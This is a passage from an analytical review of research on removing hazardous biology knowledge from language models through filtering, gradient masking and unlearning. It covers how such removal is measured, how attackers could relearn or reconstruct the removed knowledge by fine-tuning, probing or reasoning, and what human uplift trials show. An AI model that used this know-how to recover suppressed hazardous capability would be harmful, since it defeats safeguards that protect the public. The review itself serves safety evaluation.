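Differences in loss are hard to interpret. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that lowering a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2. Compute slowdown puts such differences on a common scale in four steps.

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and plot each one's loss on medical papers against its training compute. On logarithmic axes the points lie near a straight line, L = a · C^(−α), where C is compute and α sets how fast the loss falls.
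2. Train a model on filtered data with compute C_f, and measure its loss on the same papers.
3. Find the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would have that loss.
4. Divide the first amount by the second: slowdown = C_f / C_b.

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. If the trend held, a model trained with token removal would need more than 7,000 times the compute to match the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model, because the filtered models' medical loss falls more slowly as compute grows.

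These factors can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew with roughly the square of model size. With document filtering, their largest model did about as well on medical papers as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters would. With token removal, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million would.

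The second figure is less certain than the first. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is about an 890-fold range in compute, so estimating a 7,000-fold slowdown seems to involve extending the line below the smallest model. (A table of training settings also lists a 13-million-parameter model, which may have supplied a lower point.) The slowdown is clearly very large, but its size depends on the line staying straight.

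### The same models on other scales

Both kinds of filtering brought the largest model close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. The token-filtered models scored somewhat lower than the document-filtered one on the American questions and on MMLU's medical subjects, but a reader couldn't tell from these scores that one slowdown was more than 200 times the other. Rathi and Radford had found in early experiments that even their unfiltered smaller models were too weak for these exams to be useful. A model set back to the level of 330 million parameters would therefore probably be guessing already, and setting it back further could hardly lower its score.

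The researchers also had the models answer common health questions in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. They report in the text that token filtering made answers 10 times less likely to be correct, but give up to 20 times in a figure caption, which may refer to the stronger of the two versions. The judge counted a true answer as correct even if it did not address the question, so neither number measures how often the models gave useful medical advice.

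Document filtering had a milder effect than token removal. In one published sample, the models were asked whether lung cancer can be cured. The document-filtered model still named chemotherapy, radiation and surgery, while the model trained with token removal recommended "regular lung cleaning". The document-filtered model could therefore still give the basic answer despite a 30-fold slowdown and exam scores near chance.

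Finally, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, using one unlearned with RMU for comparison.

| Measure, 1.8-billion-parameter models | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| Compute slowdown | about 30-fold | over 7,000-fold |
| Size of unfiltered model with similar medical loss | about 330 million | about 22 million |
| Medical exams | near chance | near chance |
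| Text needed to relearn, compared with RMU | 1.5 times | 13 times |

The choice of scale matters a great deal here. Compute slowdown makes differences look large because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. It follows from the formula for the line that, at equal compute,

filtered loss / unfiltered loss = slowdown^α.

If α is 0.05, a 30-fold slowdown means the loss is 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means it is 56% higher. Calculating the slowdown from the losses requires raising their ratio to the 20th power, so a moderate difference in loss implies an enormous slowdown.

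Relearning is closer to a measure of the compute an attacker would need, because someone who has the weights can continue training the filtered model on text entirely about the missing subject instead of repeating the original training. On that measure, token removal was about nine times as strong as document filtering, rather than more than 200 times. That is still a substantial advantage, but a developer who reported only the 7,000 figure would exaggerate the obstacle.

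### Why filtering had more effect on larger models

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same pattern in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the paper behind AE Studio's removable modules. Their models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the subjects included cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its further improvement comes from facts specific to the subject, which a filtered model never sees.

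They call this speculation, but one of their smaller experiments fits it. They trained a model on children's stories, leaving out any about deadlines. The model predicted stories about deadlines as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times. Presumably it had learned most of what it needed from the other stories.

Roland and colleagues caution that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though filtering slows them more. Suppose a model were trained with a million times the compute of the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and filtering slowed it 7,000-fold. In the removed subject, it would match an unfiltered model trained with about 140 times the compute of the 1.8-billion-parameter model. The slowdown might be much larger at that scale if the trend continued. Rathi and Radford warn that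 the trend could also reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses or from examples it finds with a search tool.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Shilov and colleagues set out to solve the problem of missed passages with selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and deletes that part after training. They tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units.

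Articles labelled as biology pass through the whole network, but training on them changes only the reserved part. On a sample of articles labelled as other subjects, the program switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All remaining text trains the whole network normally. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text also tends to change that part most. Filtering lacks this advantage, because any biology document the filter misses is treated as ordinary training data.

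The researchers measured this effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This share also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

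Roland and colleagues tested their method with half of the labels missing. The model's loss on the removed subjects matched that of an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for data filtering. These are slowdowns of roughly 1.7 and 1.2 times, so missing labels greatly weakened both methods.

The missing labels in the Spanish experiment were a random sample, unlike the mistakes a real classifier would make. A classifier is most likely to miss text that looks unlike its examples, such as a hazardous technique described in the vocabulary of another field. The reserved part might fail to attract such text for the same reason. If the rarest material is also decisive, a test with random errors is too easy. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors among their open questions.

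The Wikipedia experiment used a real classifier, so its results include the effects of any mistakes the classifier made. Shilov and colleagues express the results as the share of training compute that a model had in effect lost. For biology, this was 95% with a narrow data filter, 96% with a broad one and 99% with SGTM. They describe SGTM as only slightly better, which is true of the percentages, but the same figures correspond to slowdowns of 20-fold, 25-fold and 100-fold. The difference in relearning was again smaller. The model with the narrow filter needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the other two needed 92 million each.

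SGTM's advantage was mostly that it removed less knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the broad filter did. The loss in those subjects was equivalent to losing 38% of the training compute, compared with 67% for the broad filter and only 7% for the narrow one. SGTM also reduced general knowledge by the equivalent of about 5% of the compute, while the filters improved it slightly by leaving more compute for other subjects.

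### What an average over text can miss

All of these slowdowns are calculated from loss, which is an average over tokens. It has the same weakness as an average over questions, probably to a greater degree, because most of the words in a scientific paper don't convey facts that anyone would need.

Suppose that one token in a thousand carries decisive knowledge, and that a filter cuts the probability a model gives to each of those tokens from 50% to 0.5%. The loss on each of them rises by ln 100, or 4.6, but the average over the whole text rises by only 0.0046. If the loss was 2.5 to begin with and α is 0.05, the slowdown is

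(1 + 0.0046 / 2.5)²⁰ ≈ 1.04.

The model has lost nearly everything decisive, but the developer measures a slowdown of 4%. Conversely, a filter could slow a model 7,000-fold in a subject while leaving those few tokens as easy to predict as before, and the average would hardly change.

Rathi and Radford reduced the problem by removing non-medical tokens from their medical test papers. Shilov and colleagues checked the loss on each token, in case a few extremely high losses had produced the high average. The loss had risen across biology tokens generally, so SGTM probably did not leave most of the model's biology knowledge intact. However, a plot of the losses on all biology tokens would look almost the same whether or not one token in a thousand had escaped the increase.

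Roland and colleagues also looked at individual tokens, but found a rather different result. When they switched off a module, most of the added loss was on a small number of specialised tokens. The two results may differ only because the groups used different methods and plotted their data differently. Neither group sorted tokens by how much they would matter to someone trying to complete a project, which is the comparison relevant to decisive knowledge.

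### How concentrated the knowledge is

Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to a model's behaviour. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a software library for this and try it on biosecurity. They took the strongly filtered model from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from WMDP's collection of hazardous papers. They then traced the model's performance on the 868 less guessable WMDP questions back through every step of the fine-tuning to score each token's influence.

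To check the scores, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without the most influential 10% of tokens. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, about 21 times the rise of 0.003 when they removed a random 10% instead. The knowledge WMDP measures therefore seems to depend heavily on a small part of even a specialised collection, which helps explain why filtering by token can work better than filtering by document.

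The result doesn't show what share of the knowledge was in that 10%, because the contributions of different parts of the text don't simply add up. Some tokens make the model worse at the test, and much of the text probably repeats itself. If contributions did add up, removing a random tenth of the text would have a tenth of the effect of removing all of it. The total effect would then be 0.03, which is less than the effect of removing the top tenth alone. The effect was also small in absolute terms. If the loss is the usual one on the correct answer, a rise of 0.062 lowers the probability of that answer by about 6%, for example from 50% to 47%.

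The tokens were influential for the average WMDP question, and Quirke and colleagues appear to have chosen them and measured the damage with the same questions. Some of the tokens may have helped the model more with the style of the test than with biology. The experiment also covered a short fine-tuning run on mostly relevant text. Influence could be distributed differently in ordinary training data, where hazardous papers are rare.

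Attribution could still help find decisive knowledge, because it can start from individual questions instead of an average. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier removes text about a subject, which may not be the text that gives a model its abilities. A developer with a short list of decisive questions could trace only those, and check whether a filter had caught the passages from which the model learned to answer them.

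## Whether rare knowledge goes first, and whether models can rebuild it

If removal takes rare knowledge before common knowledge, a small drop in the average score could hide the loss of much of a model's expertise. A large drop would also be more reassuring, because what survived would mostly be common knowledge that an attacker could find elsewhere. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) found that unlearning works better on facts that appear seldom in the training data. That is only one sense of "rare", and such facts aren't necessarily decisive for dangerous capability. Other research suggests that a capable model can reconstruct some of the lost knowledge from what remains.

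### Frequent facts are harder to unlearn

Krishnan and colleagues trained four small GPT-2-type models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies that gave details such as a person's birthday, university and employer. About a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught them how to answer questions. By the end of training, they scored around 80% on questions about the other half, with little difference between the people who appeared more often and the rest.

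The researchers then made the models unlearn one kind of fact, such as the employer, for either the frequent group or a rare group of the same size. Their main method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make the right answer less probable. They applied it only to the questions, then tested the models on the questions and on completing the biographies.

Scores on the questions fell below 20% for both groups, but on the biographies the 20-million-parameter model kept about 20 points more accuracy for the frequent group than for the rare one. A developer who tested only the questions would have thought unlearning had worked equally well on both. The larger models also kept more accuracy for the frequent group, as did models trained with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. The exception was training the models to reply "I don't know", which left accuracy on the biographies at 98% or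 more for both groups.

The researchers repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, so they could count how often a question's subject and its answer appeared near each other in that data. They used questions about national capitals, questions about who wrote particular books, and a mixed set of Wikipedia questions. In each set, the median count for the frequent facts was more than 100 times that for the rare ones. For a similar loss of general ability, unlearning again removed the rare facts more thoroughly. The text reports this result for every experiment, but in the figure captions it appears on both of the study's measures only for the capitals and the Wikipedia questions.

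Those two measures often gave different results. One scored the answers that the model wrote to reworded questions. The other showed the model a question with its correct answer and measured the probability it gave to "true". When unlearning did stop the model from writing a frequent fact, the probability score stayed at 99% or more of its original level, so the model could still recognise a fact it no longer produced. As a side effect, unlearning also lowered scores on tests with written answers, but it hardly changed scores on a short version of MMLU. Developers often use MMLU to show that unlearning has done little harm, but it may miss some of the damage.

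Lee and colleagues found the reverse with RMU, where written answers survived better than multiple-choice scores. The difference may arise because gradient ascent, unlike RMU, trains against particular written answers.

### What this could do to an average score

Suppose that a tenth of the roughly 657 WMDP biology answers that Zephyr-7B knew were rare, and that a light removal erased 80% of the rare answers and 5% of the others. The model would lose about 53 rare answers and 30 common ones, but its score would fall only from 63.7% to about 59%.

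The 80% and 5% figures are invented, and the experiments differ in several ways from the case that matters. Even the "rare" capitals appeared near their country's name a median of nearly 4,900 times, while a decisive fact might appear in only ten documents. Krishnan and colleagues used no hazardous knowledge and did not test RMU. The nearest evidence on RMU points weakly the other way. Lee and colleagues' 142 hazardous questions were harder than average, but correct answers fell proportionally less on them, though they may have been hard for reasons other than rarity.

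Filtering should also remove rare facts first, because a common fact has more chances to get through. If a filter missed 2% of documents at random, a fact that appeared in only one document would have a 2% chance of getting through, while a fact in 100 documents would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Real filters don't make mistakes at random, however, so some rare facts may be more likely to get through than this calculation implies.

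### Rare knowledge in larger models

A model can lose a rare fact only if it has learned that fact. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added examples of two artificial tasks to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and varied how often the examples appeared. When the examples were rare, only the larger models learned the tasks. The smaller ones improved briefly after each batch of examples, but training on common material then overwrote what they had learned. The small models in the filtering experiments may likewise never have learned the rarest hazardous material.

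Larger models also need fewer mentions. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters needed about 32 exposures to memorise a passage word for word, and one with 8 billion needed about 16. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models memorise more efficiently as training goes on, and that the largest of its single-layer models could eventually memorise a new sequence after seeing it once. Both results support the worry that a large model could learn from the few documents a filter misses.

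Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated how size and rarity trade off. They asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and scored whether the references were real and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A topic with a tenth as many works lowers the sum in brackets by 0.46. Doubling the model's size raises it by 0.45. If hazardous text behaved the same way, doubling a model's size would almost cancel the effect of a filter that removed 90% of the text on a topic.

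That is a lot to infer from a comparison of existing models. Smith and colleagues did not change any training data and used published works as a stand-in for training text, and their formula explains only 60% of the variation. They also argue that averages overstate models' reliability on rare topics, citing DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. But the lower score is based on about ten references, and this model's scores across all 24 topics were almost unrelated to how much researchers had published on them. The general pattern has stronger support, since the typical model did clearly better on topics with more published work.

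A model may also fail to recall a rare fact that it still stores. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones.

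Calderon and colleagues found that models built for reasoning could recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly if they reasoned before answering. The study did not cover unlearning, but reasoning might also recover facts after unlearning. If a developer tests only immediate answers, rare knowledge may seem to have gone first when it has only become harder to recall, and an attacker could try to recover it by letting the model reason for longer.

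### Working out a missing fact

Many real facts can be deduced from others, unlike those in the invented biographies, where knowing a fictional person's university does not help a model guess their birthday. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The model can work this out if it still knows that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial when the model can still deduce the target fact from what it retains.

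Tests on invented facts may make unlearning look easier than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle both text and images, facts added by fine-tuning disappeared much faster than facts from the original training. It suggests that invented facts have fewer connections to the rest of a model's knowledge.

Wei, Niu and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to 200 encyclopedic facts in each of two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each fact, they collected the related facts that the model still accepted and used a stronger model to rate how confidently the missing fact could be inferred from them. Accounting for such inferences lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings, and by over 30% in more than half. Some of these drops start from scores near zero, such as a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 on a scale where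 1 is complete removal. A more useful case is a Qwen model whose score fell from 0.70 to 0.53 while most of its neighbouring knowledge stayed intact.

Some of the inferences were closer to guesses. In one, the judge inferred that an architecture firm had created a building because the firm was known for working with the building's owner. A guess like that may still help an attacker who can check it. The result also measures what someone could reconstruct with a second, stronger model, and the unlearned model might not be able to reconstruct as much alone.

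The harder problem for developers is that they often want to keep the supporting facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues found that methods that preserved nearby knowledge usually also preserved the routes by which a model could infer the missing fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes finding the least damaging set of supporting facts to remove that would block every known route. For a hazardous fact, that set might include a lot of ordinary biology. This somewhat supports Jerry Wei's view that an effective filter would have to remove a very broad range of science.

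It does seem possible to stop a model from working out simple facts it has unlearned. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tested unlearning with direct questions and with questions that required several steps of reasoning. NPO scored 0.635 on the direct questions and 0.406 on the multi-step ones, where 1 means complete forgetting. The paper's own method scored 1.000 on both, and the model's score on unrelated facts was only slightly lower than before unlearning. However, the paper did not test whether a person or a stronger model could work out the answer by combining facts the unlearned model still gave.

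With filtering, the clues would be in the remaining training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could piece such clues together, using a harmless fact in place of a dangerous one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place labeled only "City 50337". No document named the place, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks that both attempted, but this kind of inference was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complex patterns.

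Results from Calderon and colleagues give a rough idea of how often newer models can do something similar. With reasoning, models answered 5–20% of questions about facts they did not seem to have stored. The true rate may be lower, because some of those facts may have been stored after all. But the researchers chose facts that were hard to guess, and a scientific fact that follows from well-known principles should be easier to rebuild.

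### Genome models trained without certain viruses

None of these language-model studies used hazardous knowledge. The closest study that did so tested Evo 2, a model that learns to predict DNA sequences. Its developers trained it without the viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, Princeton and other institutions, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval to find out what the model could still do with viruses that infect humans. The tests measure how well it predicts genetic sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence.

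Before further training, Evo 2's predictions about mutations had a correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements (1 would be a perfect match). Further training on viral sequences raised this to 0.164, close to the result for a protein model trained on unfiltered data. Training on some viruses also quickly improved the model's sequence predictions for unseen close relatives, but helped much less with more distant ones. Filtering out a whole branch of related material should therefore be harder to undo with further training than filtering out a few members of it.

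Wei, Che and colleagues recovered some predictive ability from Evo 2 without retraining it. Linear probes fitted to the model's activations reached correlations of about 0.15–0.16 for mutations and up to 0.46 for virulence. They take this as a sign that the model had acquired the relevant knowledge despite the filter. But a probe also learns from the measurements used to fit it. When they fitted similar probes to a Llama language model that had not been trained on genetic sequences, Evo 2 did 53% better on mutations and 77% better on virulence. The Llama probes must therefore have reached about 0.10 and 0.26, more than half of Evo 2's figures. Evo 2 did contain useful information, but less than its correlations suggest.

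Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call the abilities too modest and unreliable for easy misuse. They also note that the virulence test covered only one kind of virus, and that filtering has shown more promise in language models, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

Genome and language models both learn by predicting sequences, so both can pick up patterns that apply to material they have never seen. But related viruses share ancestry and much of their genetic sequence, so a model can learn a lot about one from another. Written knowledge is less regular. A language model might rebuild a missing fact that follows from general biology, but it has little basis for rebuilding an arbitrary detail that someone found by trial and error. BioRiskEval is therefore better evidence about the first kind of fact than about arbitrary details. It also doesn't provide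 evidence of what a language model might achieve by reasoning at length or running searches, which Evo 2 cannot do.

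## What trials with novices show about small differences

Nearly all the experiments described so far tested models by themselves. To find out whether a difference in knowledge changes what people can do, researchers have to test people using the models. Two studies did this with novices and the leading models of mid-2025, and their results seem to conflict. Access to the models did not increase the number of novices who finished the main sequence of tasks in a laboratory, but it more than tripled the accuracy of novices' answers in the study done at a computer.

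Both studies compared people who had access to a model with people who did not. Neither used a model with hazardous knowledge removed, so neither settles whether removal works. They do show how much practical help the models gave, and removal could not have taken away more than that.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they use harmless materials. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

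Participants received goals but no protocols or equipment training. They chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) formed the core sequence. Five people with only the internet completed it, compared with four with models.

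| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (a preliminary task) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The risk ratio is the share of people who succeeded with models divided by the share who succeeded without them. For the core sequence, its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

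Cell culture gave the clearest result of any single task. If the models made no difference, a lead this large would still occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%), and chance alone would produce one that large about 2.5% of the time. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so these results are suggestive at best. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

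Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers later fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit happens to be the same as for the core sequence. For the core sequence, the combined estimate was 1.32. The upper limits are the most useful results because they make a very large effect unlikely for these novices and these language models.

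Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them and behind at the other, the final step of DNA assembly. The steps within each task come in order, and someone who gives up at the second step also counts as failing every later one. An early lead therefore tends to persist, so the 21 leads are closer to four separate pieces of evidence than to 21.

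### Whether small gains multiplied

If a project's chance of success is the product of its chances at each step, small gains should compound. The risk ratios for the three core tasks multiply to about 1.6 (1.25 × 0.85 × 1.54), so about 1.6 times as many people should have completed all three tasks with models as without. Five people in the internet group completed them, which implies about eight in the model group, but only four did.

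Four could easily occur by chance when the expected number is eight. With only nine completions across both groups, the trial could not reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the share who completed it from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, the chance was 73%. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Outside experts and forecasters also predicted rates that were too high, at 12% and 27%.

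So the trial does not refute the idea that small gains multiply, but it gives better evidence on one of the assumptions behind it, that failures at different steps are independent. People had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both virus production and DNA assembly. If success at those two tasks were independent, we would expect fewer than four people across both groups to manage both, but nine did. Dropouts explain little of this gap, because counting only the people who attended nearly every session raises the expected number to just 4.4.

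Success was therefore concentrated among some participants, probably because the same abilities help with several tasks. Scores on a reasoning test did predict success at cell culture. When success clusters like this, multiplying the average success rates for each task understates the most capable people's chances of completing them all. The average loss of knowledge across all users may also be a poor guide to how the loss affects the most capable.

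The trial also shows that one difficult task can hide gains elsewhere. Fourteen people with models succeeded at virus production, compared with nine in the internet group. But only four of the 14 also completed the other core tasks, compared with five of the nine. DNA assembly required participants to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments, and the models often got sequences and materials wrong. People with models placed their first orders for materials sooner than the internet group, but did not place correct orders any sooner.

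We would expect this if the outcome depends on a step where the model is weak, though there is too little data to confirm it. A model that has lost some knowledge but still tries to answer may have a similar effect. The user would start quickly, work from bad advice, and end up no further ahead.

### Written and computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of biology problems that people can solve without a laboratory. Some were multiple-choice questions, and others involved programming or long planning. Ten of the 57 participants had no scientific background and worked on many problems, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task in one of these two conditions.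 Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), and the 4.16 seems to be one too. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a factor of about 3.5. This is still a large effect, and the group with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

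On one test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1% alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, compared with 25.3% for novices using models. Novices tended to score higher when they deferred more to the models' answers.

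Some of what a model knows therefore never reaches its user. If a developer removes knowledge that novices like these would have failed to get out of the model, or would have disbelieved, the test score falls but the novices lose nothing, though more skilled users would lose more.

Models helped on every set except a long virology planning task. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had received the published paper the task was based on, so they had to read and interpret a source instead of finding it. The researchers suspect that this is why the models added nothing. They had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions for this task, and they did not test their explanation. It does fit the argument that a piece of knowledge is decisive only if the builder cannot get it elsewhere.

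### Why the two results differ

Better models cannot explain the difference, because participants in both studies had access to models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a 3.5-fold effect is well above 2.62, the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task.

The two studies' results differ partly because they measured outcomes differently. The computer study scored each problem separately, while the main laboratory result counted only people who completed three difficult tasks. If the computer study had counted only novices who solved three problems in a row, and success on each was independent, the rates would have been 0.05³, or about 0.01%, without models and 0.17³, or about 0.5%, with them. That is roughly a 40-fold uplift, but a trial with 77 people in each group would most likely record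 no successes in either. An all-or-nothing outcome can be closer to what matters in a real project, but it can also make differences harder to detect.

Another explanation is that a novice can copy a model's answer into a form but cannot copy a manual skill. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show technique better than text does. But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation badly. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and models helped more clearly there than on any other task. The models did worst at DNA assembly, much of which is work with written sequences.

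The laboratory novices may also have used the models badly. About 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But neither heavier use of the models nor more uploads predicted success at cell culture. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that such trials may underestimate what models can do in practice, because people and software developers need time to learn how to use them. The author also stresses that the trial covered only one threat, novices learning laboratory work. Trials of expert teams trying to design something new would be much harder to run.

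Even a large uplift in the laboratory need not mean an equal increase in danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They thought it would be about twice as likely.

### Errors that would sink a plan

Developers have also tested people's ability to write plans, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one such trial, by Anthropic, and none by the other six developers it reviewed.

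A later trial by Anthropic came closer to measuring decisive knowledge than an average score does. To test Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the company gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 and also checked it against 18 "critical-failure gates". Failing any one of these would guarantee that the whole procedure failed.

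The table gives the average number of gates failed. The last column shows how often a protocol would pass all 18 if every gate were equally hard and failures were independent.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average gates failed | Chance of passing all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
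| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |

No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best one with Mythos Preview still failed two gates. Counting only complete protocols would therefore have shown no difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. But measured by gates failed, biologists with Mythos Preview made about a third fewer fatal errors than those with Opus 4.6. On the simple assumptions in the table, they were about 27 times as likely to produce a complete protocol, though their chance was still below 1%. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. On the same assumptions, about 15% of protocols would pass every gate at an average of 1.8 failures.

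The two models were much closer on some automated tests, including two long virology planning tasks on which Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91. So a small difference in test scores accompanied a larger difference in fatal errors. However, the groups were small, and the error counts did not always fall as the models' general ability rose. People with Opus 4.6 failed one more gate on average than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the earlier trial gave people four days for the work instead of three. None of these models was a version of another with knowledge removed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of biology knowledge from that of better reasoning.

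Counting fatal errors is also flawed, because it doesn't show how easily someone could correct them. A colleague might spot one mistake in minutes, while another might require knowledge that nobody on the project has, and only the second kind involves decisive knowledge. The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote as an agent each failed three to five gates, possibly the same few each time. Five runs are too few to be sure, and Anthropic reports only the totals, so readers can't tell which knowledge was missing.

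Anthropic's testing of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, suggests that whether an error matters depends on the user. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. Some mistakes were serious, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more.

In a defensive exercise with the same model, five teams each paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, and tried to devise a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The specialists mostly added small technical points, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. The small gap in average scores could be harmless, or it could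 decide whether the strategy worked, and expert grades for a written plan can't show which. The exercise also had no comparison team working without the model.

### A ceiling on what removal could take away

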